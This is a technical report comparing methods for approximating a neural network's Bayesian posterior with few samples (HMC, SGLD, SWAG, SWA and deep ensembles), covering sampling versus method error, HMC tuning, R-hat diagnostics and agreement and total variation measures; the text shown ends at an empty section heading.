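# Approximating a neural network's Bayesian posterior with few samples: HMC, SGLD, SWAG and SWA compared

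## The posterior of a neural network and the cost of sampling it

A Bayesian neural network predicts with a probability distribution over its weights. The weights are the numbers, often millions of them, that determine how the network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a probability for each possible label. Ordinary training looks for one good setting of the weights, but a data set rarely determines them uniquely, and settings that fit the training data equally well can disagree about new inputs. A Bayesian network averages the predictions of all settings, counting each in proportion to its probability given the data.

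Bayesian methods were the state of the art for neural networks in the late 1990s but became largely intractable as networks grew, according to *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Maddox, Garipov and colleagues, 2019). Nobody can average predictions over every setting of a large network's weights, so practitioners average the predictions of a handful of networks instead. How closely this approximates the full average depends on how many networks they use and how those networks were produced.

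### Prior, likelihood and model average

Write w for the full set of weights and D for the training data. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the weights after seeing the data:

p(w|D) = p(D|w) p(w) / p(D)

The left-hand side is the posterior, and one full set of weights drawn from it is a posterior sample. The likelihood, p(D|w), is the probability that a network with weights w assigns to the training labels. If the examples are independent, it is a product with one factor per example. In classification, each factor is the probability the network assigns to the correct label after its final step, the softmax, turns raw scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The prior, p(w), is the distribution we assume for the weights before seeing any data. The denominator, p(D), also called the evidence, is a single number that makes the posterior integrate to one.

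The usual prior is N(0, α²I), under which the weights are independent and each has a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation α.

−log p(w|D) = −log p(D|w) + ‖w‖²/(2α²) + constant

The first term on the right is the cross-entropy loss that ordinary classifiers minimise. The second is a penalty on large weights, called L2 regularisation. Under plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which trains a network by small downhill steps on random batches of data, this penalty is equivalent to weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. Maddox and colleagues note that the equivalence is exact only without momentum, and that with momentum the implied prior still has a Gaussian-like form. Training with weight decay therefore searches for the highest point of a posterior.

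*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) used a prior variance of 1/5 for a network trained on 40,960 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. This prior adds 2.5‖w‖² to the summed loss, or about 0.00006‖w‖² per image.

To predict the label y of a new input x, the Bayesian recipe averages over the posterior:

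p(y|x,D) = ∫ p(y|x,w) p(w|D) dw ≈ (1/S) Σ p(y|x,w_s)

Here w_1 to w_S are posterior samples. The integral is the true model average, and the sum is the approximation a computer can calculate. The sum averages predicted probabilities, not weights or class votes.

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, treat a single trained network as the crudest approximation to averaging over the posterior, with one point standing in for the whole distribution. This does little harm if the posterior is narrow or if the networks in it make similar predictions. They argue that neither condition holds for modern networks, because the data leave the weights underspecified and the many settings that fit well represent different hypotheses.

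The usual score for predicted probabilities is the log-likelihood, the mean log probability that a method gives to the correct answers on test inputs. Higher is better, and the maximum is zero. Many papers report the negative log-likelihood (NLL) instead, for which lower is better. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, explain that the log-likelihood is a sound choice because it is a proper scoring rule, so a forecast gets the best expected score only if it equals the true distribution.

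A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the inputs it labels with 80% confidence have that label. Maddox and colleagues check this by sorting test inputs into 20 bins by confidence and comparing mean confidence with accuracy in each bin. Expected calibration error, the common summary, is the average size of the gap between the two, weighted by the number of inputs in each bin. A model can be perfectly calibrated and still useless, for example if it assigns 10% probability to each of ten equally common classes on every input.

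Averaging the predictions of badly calibrated networks can give a well-calibrated prediction. Izmailov and colleagues found that, on some CIFAR-10 test images, the probability of the true label swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1 across posterior samples. Each of these networks is far too confident, but the mean probability over many of them can be a reasonable 0.7.

### Why the integral has no closed form

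In linear regression with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, the posterior is Gaussian and the integral over the weights has an exact formula. A neural network's output depends nonlinearly on its weights, so the product of the likelihood and the prior belongs to no standard family, and neither the marginal likelihood p(D) nor the model average has a known formula.

A neural network has too many weights for brute-force integration. One of the image classifiers in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Laurent, Aldea and Franchi, 2023) has only 392 weights, yet a grid with ten values per weight would have 10³⁹² points. Sampling avoids both the grid and p(D), because a sampler needs only ratios of posterior densities, in which p(D) cancels, or the gradient of the log density, in which p(D) drops out as a constant.

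The posterior is hard to sample because it has many basins, connected regions of weights with low training loss like the one a training run ends in, and many of these basins are copies of one another. In a network with one hidden layer, swapping two hidden units along with their incoming and outgoing connections changes the weight vector but not the function. The likelihood depends only on the function, and the Gaussian prior depends only on the length of the weight vector, so the posterior density is the same at both points. According to *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries* (Gelberg, van der Ouderaa and colleagues, 2024), a fully connected network with hidden layers of d₁, d₂, … units has up to d₁!·d₂!·… equivalent versions of every posterior peak. For a single hidden layer of 50 units, that is about 3×10⁶⁴. Laurent and colleagues trained a network with two hidden units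 10,000 times and plotted the output weights. The main peak appeared twice, as a mirror image.

A sampler that explores one of these copies thoroughly loses nothing from the model average by missing the others, because networks in two copies of the same peak predict identically. The copies do matter to methods that average weights, since weights from different basins generally cannot be averaged, although predictions can. Suppose one network has hidden units A and B, and its copy has them in the order B and A. Averaging the two weight vectors gives a network with two identical units, each halfway between A and B, which may fit the data badly.

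Networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, also have a continuous symmetry. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged. The L2 penalty does change, so a Gaussian prior gives these versions unequal density. Laurent and colleagues found that even with weight decay, their small trained networks never reached the rescaled version with the lowest penalty.

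It is less clear how many basins would remain after discarding copies. *On permutation symmetries in Bayesian neural network posteriors* (2023) reports that, after a suitable reordering of hidden units, separately found approximate solutions are connected by straight lines along which the fit stays good. Some of the apparent isolation of basins therefore comes from how the units are numbered. However, the networks at the two ends of such a line can still predict differently, and the model average needs to cover those differences.

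### Four methods and a baseline

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) gives the weights an artificial momentum, simulates their motion over the loss surface as if they were a puck sliding without friction, then accepts or rejects the end point to correct for numerical error. Neal (2011), in *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*, traces the method to a 1987 physics paper and its first statistical use to his own work on neural networks.

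*Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Welling and Teh, 2011) introduced stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which takes ordinary training steps on small batches and adds Gaussian noise scaled to the step size. The noise keeps the weights moving through the posterior instead of settling at a peak. SGLD skips the accept-or-reject test, which would require a pass over all the data.

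Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) continues training at a high constant or cyclical learning rate and averages the weights it passes through. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018) describe the result in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* as one network in the same basin as the solution from ordinary training.

SWA-Gaussian (SWAG), from Maddox and colleagues, also records how the weights vary around that average and fits a Gaussian to them. Users can then sample as many networks from the Gaussian as the compute available for prediction allows.

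HMC and SGLD each produce a chain, a sequence of weight settings from one starting point, from which the user keeps some as samples.

The usual baseline is the deep ensemble, which averages the predicted probabilities of several networks trained separately from different random starts. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained each network on the full training set in a different random order and recommended five networks as a default. They presented the method as an alternative to Bayesian networks. Wilson and Izmailov instead regard it as an effective way to approximate the model average. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, which argues for wider use of sampling, accept it as a strong baseline but hold that it validly approximates the posterior only in special cases. Both views can be right, since a set of networks may give nearly the right average without being distributed like the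 posterior.

### Two budgets

Computation is needed first to produce the networks. SWA adds almost none to a normal training run, and a deep ensemble of five networks takes five runs. Izmailov and colleagues' HMC run on CIFAR-10 took as much computation as 60 million epochs (passes through the data) of ordinary training. Sommer and Rügamer report that faster samplers now take about as long as the initial training, once each chain has a good starting point, whereas older methods and software took 10 or 100 times as long.

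Every prediction also takes more work, because averaging over S networks requires S forward passes per input. The user must store S copies of the weights too, unless they draw the networks afresh from something like SWAG's Gaussian. A ResNet-18, a mid-sized image classifier with 11.2 million weights, takes up about 45 megabytes at four bytes per weight. Fifty copies take up 2.2 gigabytes and a thousand take up 45 gigabytes. Disk space for that is cheap, and Sommer and Rügamer advise saving most samples and condensing them later. The forward passes are the harder problem. By their comparison, prediction with recent sampled networks can be up to 1,000 times as computationally demanding as with a single network, even after spreading the work over processors.

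A method can take little compute to train but a lot to make predictions. On CIFAR-100, Maddox and colleagues measured a log-likelihood of −0.660 for one SWAG solution, compared with −0.692 for an ensemble of three networks and −0.648 for an ensemble of five. SWAG came close to the ensemble of five with a fifth of the training, but they drew 30 networks from each SWAG solution at test time, so it needed six times as many forward passes. On a small regression task, Sommer and Rügamer found that a single chain matched an ensemble of 35 networks in less time, but the chain held 1,000 samples, so each prediction required running nearly 29 times as many networks.

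In this report, "few" networks means roughly 1 to 50, a range in which prediction takes a tolerable amount of compute for many uses. Thinning a long chain to 20 networks reduces the compute needed for prediction, but not the compute already used to run the chain.

### Sampling error and method error

Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2019), in *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision*, observe that the quality of an approximate model average depends on the number of samples and on the method that generates them. Each dependence has its own kind of error. Sampling error is the part of the gap to the true model average that comes from using few samples and would vanish with more. Method error is the part that would remain with unlimited samples, because the method draws from the wrong distribution. For one predicted probability and S independent draws, the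 expected squared gap is

b² + σ²/S

where b is the method error and σ² is the variance of that probability from one drawn network to the next. Exact sampling makes b zero but does nothing about σ²/S.

A hypothetical case like the swinging predictions above shows how much this can matter. Suppose that for one test image, 70% of the posterior consists of networks that give the correct label a probability of 0.99, and the other 30% consists of networks that give it 0.01. The true model average is 0.696. Suppose also that a sampler that uses little compute draws the two kinds of network in slightly wrong proportions, 68% and 32%.

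| Networks averaged | Typical distance from the true average | Expected log probability of the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 exact draw | 0.45 | −1.39 |
| 5 exact draws | 0.20 | −0.42 |
| 50 slightly wrong draws | 0.07 | −0.40 |
| 50 exact draws | 0.06 | −0.37 |
| Unlimited slightly wrong draws | 0.02 | −0.39 |
| Unlimited exact draws | 0 | −0.36 |

Five exact posterior samples do worse on both measures than fifty samples from a slightly biased sampler. With only five networks, random variation between samples causes more error than the bias does. The bias becomes the larger source of error only with many more networks.

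If the approximate sampler had erred in the other direction, giving 72% instead of 68%, its log probability with unlimited draws would have been −0.33. That is better than the exact average's, even though the method error would have been the same size. Log-likelihood can't establish that a method is close to the true model average, because it compares predictions with the labels. Measuring that closeness requires comparing the two sets of predictions directly, with measures such as agreement and total variation.

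Real methods fit the division into method error and sampling error imperfectly. Successive samples in a chain resemble one another, so 50 of them carry less information than 50 independent draws, and the σ²/S term understates the sampling error. SWA yields a single network rather than a distribution, so its user can't reduce the error by drawing more samples. HMC has no method error in the limit of an infinitely long chain, but a finite chain may miss whole regions of the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues attribute the method error of stochastic-gradient samplers such as SGLD to the missing accept-or-reject test and the noise from computing gradients on part of the data. Sommer and Rügamer reply that with small enough steps, the error from the missing test usually matters less than poor starting points and too few samples. The table supports this for small S, but the balance in a real network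 depends on b and σ, which can be found only by comparison with a trusted reference.

A small set of networks can also be built without drawing randomly from the posterior. Wilson and Izmailov argue that an accurate predictive distribution does not require posterior samples. Gustafsson and colleagues suggest that a deep ensemble can do well with few members because training runs from separate random starts are likely to end in different basins, so even a small set captures some of the posterior's variety. Such a set has some method error, but its networks repeat each other less.

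## Building a long-run reference with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

To separate method error from sampling error, we need a stand-in for the true model average. HMC is the natural choice because its method error vanishes as the chain grows. Izmailov and colleagues report that most HMC experiments on neural networks before 2021 used small networks and data sets and took at most about 100 gradient steps per iteration. Their run took 70,248 steps per iteration on a 20-layer image classifier, and later work still treats that run as the reference.

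### One iteration of HMC

Write m for the vector of momenta that HMC gives the weights, and f(w) = log p(D|w) + log p(w) for the log posterior without its unknown constant. If −f(w) is the height of the surface on which the puck slides, the puck's total energy is −f(w) + ½‖m‖², its height plus its kinetic energy. One iteration has four steps:

1. Draw a fresh momentum m from a standard Gaussian, N(0, I).
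2. Simulate the motion with a fixed number of "leapfrog" steps of size Δ. Each one changes the momentum by half a step, m ← m + (Δ/2)∇f(w), then the weights by a full step, w ← w + Δm, then the momentum by another half step.
3. Call the end point (w', m') and accept it with probability min{1, exp(f(w') − f(w) + ½‖m‖² − ½‖m'‖²)}.
4. After an acceptance, w' is the next sample. After a rejection the chain stays at w, which counts as a sample again.

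The exponent in the acceptance rule is the energy the puck has lost along the way. A frictionless puck's energy stays constant, so with perfect simulation the chain would accept every proposal. Leapfrog steps have a finite size, which makes the energy drift, and the acceptance test corrects for that drift. The formula can be this simple because leapfrog steps are exactly reversible and preserve volume.

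The test is strict because it depends on the total energy, not the energy per training example. With 40,960 images, a rise of one unit in the total is only 0.00002 per image, yet it lowers the chance of acceptance to 37%.

The HMC pseudocode of Izmailov and colleagues misprints the acceptance rule, so an implementation based on it should use the rule above instead. The printed rule uses the ratio f(w')/f(w), but because f is already a logarithm, it should use the exponential of the difference. It also applies the factor ½ to only one of the two momentum terms. As printed, the rule would reject almost every proposal, because ½‖m‖² − ‖m'‖² is very negative in a network with many thousands of weights. The team reports acceptance rates of 72% and higher, so their program evidently used the correct rule.

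### Choosing the trajectory length and the step size

The trajectory length τ is the step size Δ times the number of leapfrog steps. Each leapfrog step needs a new gradient over the whole training set, so one iteration takes τ/Δ passes through the data. If τ is too short, the weights barely move before a new momentum changes their direction, and successive samples are nearly identical.

Izmailov and colleagues set τ = πα/2, where α is the standard deviation of the prior. The reason is easiest to see with the data left out. Under the prior N(0, α²I) alone, each weight moves like a mass on a spring:

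w(t) = w(0) cos(t/α) + α m(0) sin(t/α)

After a quarter of a cycle, at t = πα/2, the cosine is 0 and the sine is 1, so the weight equals α m(0). Since the momentum came from a standard Gaussian, the new weight is a draw from N(0, α²), independent of the old one. A trajectory twice as long would be useless because it would take every weight to −w(0).

For a prior variance of 1/5, α is 0.447 and τ is 0.702. With a step size of 10⁻⁵, each sample takes 70,248 leapfrog steps.

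The team argues that in large networks the prior mostly sets the posterior's scale, even though the two distributions differ. In their samples, the standard deviation of most individual weights was close to α, and only a few were much larger. This check is partly circular because it relies on samples produced with the same trajectory length. More convincingly, they varied the length and found that longer trajectories gave better accuracy and log-likelihood.

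To see the effect of the step size, they ran 50 iterations at each of four step sizes with the accept-or-reject test switched off, and recorded how often proposals would have passed it. The second column here is calculated from a trajectory length of 0.702.

| Step size | Gradient steps per sample | Mean acceptance probability | Log-likelihood of the model average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 70,248 | 72.2% | −0.331 |
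| 0.00005 | 14,050 | 46.3% | −0.3406 |
| 0.0001 | 7,025 | 22.2% | −0.3407 |
| 0.0005 | 1,405 | 12.5% | −0.895 |

Steps ten times as large need a tenth of the computation and lose only 0.01 in log-likelihood. This gives some support to Sommer and Rügamer's argument that requiring the test in high dimensions wastes computation because acceptance rates become extremely low. But leaving out the test is risky. The uncorrected chain in the last row kept producing networks, but their average was far worse. For a reference that is supposed to have no method error, the small step and the test are worth the extra computation.

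HMC also needs a log posterior that it can evaluate exactly, which rules out some standard parts of image training. Batch normalisation rescales a network's internal signals using statistics of the whole batch, so the prediction for one image depends on the others and the likelihood no longer splits into one factor per image. The team replaced it with filter response normalisation, which handles each image separately. They also left out data augmentation, which trains on randomly altered copies of the images, because it makes f(w) random and corresponds to no valid likelihood. Replacing ReLU units with SiLU, a smooth alternative, raised the acceptance rate.

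The reference therefore describes the posterior of one particular model. A method that trains the same network with augmentation or a different prior variance approximates a different posterior, which accounts for part of the method's distance from the reference.

### The 2021 run

On CIFAR-10, Izmailov and colleagues ran three chains from different random starting points. They discarded the first 50 iterations of each chain as burn-in and kept the next 240, which gave 720 posterior samples. Some are duplicates, because a rejected proposal repeats the previous network. At an acceptance rate of 72%, about 520 would be distinct.

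The three chains ran 870 iterations in total, with 70,248 steps each, which accounts for the total of just over 60 million epochs. The team's list of settings gives 50 million, which matches the 720 iterations kept after burn-in. An ordinary training run in the study took 500 epochs, so the reference used about as much computation as 120,000 ordinary runs.

They spread the work over 512 TPUs, Google's processors for machine learning. Each TPU held 80 images, computed the gradient on them and pooled the result with the others. They used only 40,960 of the 50,000 training images so that the images would divide evenly among the TPUs. One sample took roughly an hour, so a chain of 290 iterations takes about 12 days.

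They ran two more references with the same procedure. One used CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in 100 classes, with three chains of 40 samples each. The other used IMDB, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, with a small text network and three chains of 400 samples each. For IMDB, the prior variance was 1/40, which shortened the trajectory to 24,836 steps, and each sample took 105 seconds.

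### What a short HMC run gives

Running HMC briefly is a poor way to get a few networks, because the early iterations have to be discarded as burn-in. To find out how many to discard, Izmailov and colleagues dropped progressively more of them and measured the accuracy and log-likelihood of the remaining samples. On IMDB, 10 iterations of burn-in were enough. On CIFAR-10, performance rose slowly and levelled off at about 50 iterations.

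With a burn-in of 50 iterations and the CIFAR-10 settings, the computation works out as follows:

| Samples kept | Epochs of computation | Equivalent in ordinary training runs | Share spent on burn-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 million | 7,200 | 98% |
| 5 | 3.9 million | 7,700 | 91% |
| 40 | 6.3 million | 12,600 | 56% |
| 240 (one full chain) | 20.4 million | 40,700 | 17% |
| 720 (three full chains) | 61.1 million | 122,000 | 17% |

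The first usable network takes more than 140 times the computation of the team's deep ensemble of 50 networks. After burn-in, further samples take comparatively little computation, so there is little reason to stop after five.

That first network is also likely to be worse than one from ordinary training. Ordinary training moves toward a peak of the posterior, whereas a posterior sample usually lies well below the peak because far more of the weight space is away from it than near it. In a Gaussian with d dimensions, a typical draw has a log density about d/2 below the maximum. With 100,000 weights, the difference is about 50,000, and in a neural network some of it comes from a worse fit to the training data. Izmailov and colleagues describe individual HMC samples as inferior to ordinarily trained networks and credit the strong results to averaging.

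Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024), in *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, illustrate how loosely posterior samples can fit the training data. They sampled a similar 20-layer network with stochastic-gradient HMC, which computes gradients on small batches and skips HMC's accept-reject test. At the standard temperature of 1, single samples classified about 88% of the training images correctly, while the average of the samples classified 89% of unseen test images correctly. They trained with data augmentation, which makes this underfitting worse, so the figures for the 2021 run would differ.

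How well a single sample predicts compared with an ordinarily trained network varies from task to task. In *Connecting the Dots*, Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues (2024) sampled small regression networks with the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), a version of HMC that tunes its own trajectory length and step size. On a data set about concrete, one random sample had a prediction error of 0.554, against 0.317 for an ordinarily trained network, 0.282 for a deep ensemble of 12 and 0.258 for the average over all samples. On a data set about aerofoils, the single sample (0.250) did about as well as the trained network (0.252), and the full average (0.182) beat the ensemble (0.239). They had discarded every chain that did no better than a linear model, which makes the sampler look somewhat better than it is.

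In a comparison of prior variances on CIFAR-10 and IMDB, Izmailov and colleagues found that averaging just 40 samples from a single chain beat ordinary training at every variance they tried. They warn that these shorter chains perform less well than the full-length ones.

Short runs are more practical on small problems. The same team ran one chain with 10 burn-in iterations and 90 more on five standard regression data sets, using a network of 50 hidden units and a single graphics processor. HMC matched or beat every alternative, including SGLD and SWAG, except for a slightly higher prediction error on one data set.

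However, success on small networks depends heavily on the settings. When Sommer and colleagues ran HMC with fixed settings across many small architectures, its chains beat a linear model in only 1% of experiments. NUTS did much better, at least with bounded activation functions such as tanh. With ReLU, many chains got stuck near their starting point almost at once, and extending the warm-up from 10,000 steps to as many as 100,000 rarely helped. Someone building a reference for a small network would do better to begin with NUTS, or to start the chains from trained networks, an approach covered in a later section.

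### How R-hat compares chains

The usual check on a long run is R-hat, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. It applies to any single number that a network yields, such as the value of one weight or the probability of "cat" for one test image. Take N samples of that number from each of M chains. Let W be the average variance within a chain and V the variance of the M chain means. The version that Izmailov and colleagues used is

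σ² = W(N − 1)/N + V

R-hat = (σ²/W)(M + 1)/M − (N − 1)/(MN)

If all chains cover the same region, V is close to zero, σ² is close to W and R-hat is close to 1. If three chains instead settle around −1, 0 and 1 for some weight, each with a standard deviation of 0.2, then W is 0.04, V is 1 and R-hat is about 34.

R-hat was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted test probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB. It was also low for most weights, but very large for some. The team concluded that the chains mix well in their predictions but sample from different distributions in weight space.

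A threshold of 1.1 is fairly loose. With three chains of 240 samples, it allows the chain means to vary by 28% of the standard deviation within a chain, which is the variation we would expect if each chain contained only about 13 independent samples. A participant in *HMC for Bayesian neural networks?*, a discussion on the forum for the statistical software Stan, points out that current recommendations are 1.05 or even 1.01. *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (2026) also treats values up to 1.01 as satisfactory.

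The comparison is a little unfair to the 2021 run, because the limits of 1.01 and 1.05 apply to a different version of R-hat. The usual version takes the square root of σ²/W, as defined in *Convergence of Independence Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms in High Dimensions* (2026). On that scale, the 2021 threshold of 1.1 becomes about 1.04, which satisfies the 1.05 limit but not the 1.01 limit. Even so, R-hat exceeds the 2021 threshold for 9% of the CIFAR-10 probabilities.

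The large R-hats for some weights are less alarming, because symmetry alone can cause them. If two chains find the same function but order the hidden units differently, a given weight has a different role in each chain, and its R-hat will be large even though the predictions agree. *Bayesian neural networks via MCMC* (2023) reports much larger weight R-hats for a neural network than for a linear model, and attributes most of them to posteriors with several peaks. In *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026), adjustments that improved the diagnostics for the weights did not appreciably change the predictions.

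Low R-hat values for weights are also weak evidence of convergence. A weight that the data hardly constrain follows the prior in every chain, so its R-hat is close to 1 regardless of how the rest of the network behaves. Matthew Hoffman, a co-author of the 2021 study, also notes in the Stan forum discussion that a sampler could validly shuffle the hidden units at random while sampling. This would make the weight R-hats look excellent without improving the predictions.

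### Whether the chains reached the posterior

A more basic objection is that good mixing in predictions doesn't show that the chains sampled the posterior. The model average has to weight each basin by its posterior mass, which depends on the basin's volume as well as its height. Suppose one basin holds 90% of the mass and another 10%, but every chain divides its time equally between them. The chains then agree and every R-hat is close to 1, but the average is wrong. People who raise this objection suspect that the HMC chains hopped rapidly between basins and spent too long in small ones, whose networks generalise poorly. They see HMC's supposedly worse generalisation than ordinary training as a sign of this.

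HMC fell behind ordinary training on artificially corrupted images (covered in a later section), not on normal CIFAR-10 test images, where HMC was about 90% accurate and ordinary training about 83%. Poor results on corrupted images wouldn't prove that the sampler failed. The Bayesian average is the best possible prediction only if the prior and likelihood describe the data correctly, and a model of clean photographs does not describe corrupted ones.

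Rapid hopping between basins is not a problem, because a chain that crosses often will soon sample them in the right proportions. The acceptance test guarantees that, in the long run, the chain moves from basin A to basin B as often as from B to A. If A has nine times the mass of B, each stay in A must therefore last nine times as long on average. The proportions go wrong when crossings are rare, because the starting point then determines which basins the chain samples at all.

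The chains probably rarely crossed between isolated basins. Izmailov and colleagues consider such jumps extremely unlikely and believe that each chain moved through one connected region with a complicated shape. To picture this region, they plotted the posterior density on the plane through three samples from the same chain, 50 iterations apart. The samples appeared to sit on three separate peaks, so the chain must have travelled between them by a route outside the plane. The same plot for samples from three different chains looked more regular and symmetric, which they took as a sign that the chains had not fully mixed in weight space.

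Staying in one such region would do no harm if all of them contained the same variety of functions, and some evidence suggests they do. For a fixed amount of computation, two or three chains gave only slightly better accuracy and log-likelihood than one. On a toy regression problem, two chains started at different random points produced almost identical predictions.

However, the chains do not agree completely on CIFAR-10. If the order of the hidden units were the only obstacle to mixing, the predictions would mix perfectly even though the weights did not. Hoffman notes in the forum discussion that the predictions did not quite do so. In *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2022) examined the released samples and found that all three chains gave the same most likely class for 90% of the test images. To see how much of the disagreement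 could come from having few samples, they simulated chains by resampling the first chain with replacement. The simulated chains agreed on more than 94% of images. They concluded that each chain explores only part of the posterior and that further chains would probably find new parts.

The gap between 90% and 94% probably overstates the problem. Resampling treats a chain's 240 networks as independent, which they are not, so a real chain's average can vary more by chance than resampling suggests. The disagreement between chains is harder to dismiss for corrupted images, where agreement among the three real chains fell below 60% for some types of corruption, while agreement among the resampled chains stayed above 94%.

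Sommer and Rügamer doubt that either kind of R-hat can establish whether the chains have converged. They call diagnostics on weights uninformative because of the symmetries, and they argue that diagnostics on predictions can encourage a misleading uniformity. Chains in different regions of the posterior should predict differently, and their average benefits from that variety, so a test that requires agreement favours chains that have all explored the same region. This is a fair defence of a method that combines many chains. It is a weaker defence of the 2021 reference, which combines only three. If those chains differ, their average depends on which regions they happened to start in, and it weights each region equally whatever its posterior mass.

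Part of the objection still holds, because nobody has shown that the chains visited different basins, rather than reordered copies of the same ones, in proportion to their mass. All three chains started the same way and ran for the same time, so they could all have missed the same basins, and comparing them would not reveal it. *Convergence of Independence Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms in High Dimensions* makes this point mathematically for a simpler family of samplers, whose proposals ignore the current position. If a chain behaves throughout its run like a converged chain for some other distribution, any diagnostic computed from its output can indicate convergence to the right distribution when the chain has not reached it, and the same reasoning applies to HMC.

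The study's paper acknowledges that undiscovered regions could in theory contain most of the posterior mass. Hoffman, one of its authors, doubts in the forum discussion that "anyone (including us) has actually gotten an unbiased sample". Sommer and Rügamer say that nobody can guarantee convergence for a high-dimensional Bayesian neural network with a realistic amount of computation.

For practical purposes, the long-run reference is a good estimate of the model average over the regions that HMC reaches from random starting points. If a method's predictions are much further from the chains' predictions than those are from each other, the method approximates this average poorly. The reference is too imprecise to rank two methods whose distances from it differ by less than the chains differ from each other, and it is less reliable on corrupted images than on ordinary ones.

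### Newer and larger runs

No larger run of full-data HMC seems to have replaced the 2021 samples. Marek and colleagues call these samples "extremely high-fidelity", but for their own experiments on the same type of network they used the stochastic-gradient version of HMC, which takes less compute. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, still cite the 2021 run as the more accurate inference for judging claims about temperature.

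Researchers have since sampled much larger networks by giving up exactness. Sommer and Rügamer list an image classifier with 11.2 million weights, another with 73 million, and a version of the language model Llama 3 in which 218 million of 8 billion weights were sampled. These projects used stochastic gradients without the full accept-or-reject test. They compared the sampled networks with ensembles or ordinary training on accuracy, log-likelihood, calibration and similar scores. These comparisons show that the sampled networks predict well, but they don't measure the method error. Sommer and Rügamer also call for standard collections of posterior samples for testing new methods.

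## Measuring how far a few samples are from the reference

To compare a method with the long-run reference, let q_i(k) be the probability that the reference gives to class k on test input i, and let p_i(k) be the probability from the method. With n test inputs, Izmailov and colleagues compute:

agreement = (1/n) Σ_i 1[argmax_k q_i(k) = argmax_k p_i(k)]

total variation = (1/n) Σ_i ½ Σ_k |q_i(k) − p_i(k)|

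The term 1[…] equals 1 if the two distributions have the same most likely class and 0 if they don't. On a single input, total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same set of classes. If total variation is 0.1, for instance, their probabilities of "cat or dog" differ by at most 0.1.

### What agreement, total variation and entropy miss

Agreement doesn't measure confidence. If the reference gives "cat" a probability of 0.51 in a two-class problem and the method gives it 0.99, they agree, although the total variation is 0.48. If the method gives it 0.49, they disagree, although the total variation is 0.02. A method can choose a different class from the reference only if its total variation on that input is at least half the gap between the reference's top two probabilities. So when agreement and total variation are both low, most disagreements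 are on inputs where the reference's top two classes are nearly tied.

Total variation is barely affected by errors in small probabilities. Raising a class from 0.0001 to 0.01 changes the total variation by about 0.01, but if that class is correct, the log loss (the negative log of its probability) falls from 9.2 to 4.6. Total variation also has no sign, so if the reference gives its top class 0.8, methods that give it 0.7 and 0.9 get the same score. Averaging over test inputs also hides how the errors are spread, since a mean of 0.1 could come from an error of 0.1 on every image or from 0.5 on a fifth of them and none on the rest.

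Predictive entropy supplies the missing sign. For one input it is

H = −Σ_k p(k) log p(k)

The entropy of a prediction is zero when one class has all the probability, and reaches its maximum, log K, when all K classes are equally likely. Izmailov and colleagues plotted the entropies of each method's CIFAR-10 predictions alongside those of HMC. Ordinary training and deep ensembles gave more confident predictions than HMC, while SGLD's were slightly less confident. SGLD and the deep ensemble had similar total variation on this task, so total variation alone would not have shown that they erred in opposite directions.

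Entropy doesn't depend on which class gets the probability. In a two-class problem, predictions of 0.9 and 0.1 for "cat" have the same entropy, although the total variation distance between them is 0.8. A method can also match the reference's entropy histogram while being uncertain about different images, so it is better to compare entropies image by image.

All three measures also treat inputs separately. Suppose the reference gives class A a probability of 0.7 on each of two images. The probability that both are A is about 0.7 if the same networks predict A on both images, but about 0.49 if the networks that predict A on one are unrelated to those that predict it on the other. A method could match the reference on each image and still get this joint probability wrong.

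### Exact samples also miss the reference

Consider an input with two classes, A and B, on which every posterior sample is nearly certain and 70% of them favour A. The true model average gives A a probability of 0.7. Five independent exact samples pick the wrong class, B, if at most two of them favour A. The chance of that is

0.3⁵ + 5(0.7)(0.3⁴) + 10(0.7²)(0.3³) = 0.163

If k of the five favour A, the total variation is |k/5 − 0.7|. Weighting each value of k by its probability gives an expected total variation of 0.173. The same calculation for other numbers of samples gives:

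| Exact samples averaged | Chance of picking B | Expected total variation | Expected entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.420 | 0 |
| 5 | 16.3% | 0.173 | 0.49 |
| 25 | 1.7% | 0.074 | 0.59 |
| 50 | 0.2% | 0.051 | 0.60 |
| Unlimited | 0% | 0 | 0.61 |

This table contains no method error. On a test set of such inputs, five perfect posterior samples would reach only 84% agreement. They would also look overconfident, because the entropy of an average of a few samples is too low in expectation.

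Real test sets contain many inputs that are easier than the example. Izmailov and colleagues plotted some CIFAR-10 images on which HMC samples swing between extremes, and others on which every sample gives the true class a probability close to 1, which leaves almost no sampling error. If a fifth of a test set resembled the example and all samples agreed on the rest, five exact samples would have an agreement of 96.7% and a total variation of 0.035.

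With more than a few samples, the expected total variation on a two-class input is about 0.8σ/√S, where S is the number of samples and σ is the standard deviation of the predicted probability across posterior samples. Halving this distance takes four times as many samples.

### The penalty in log loss

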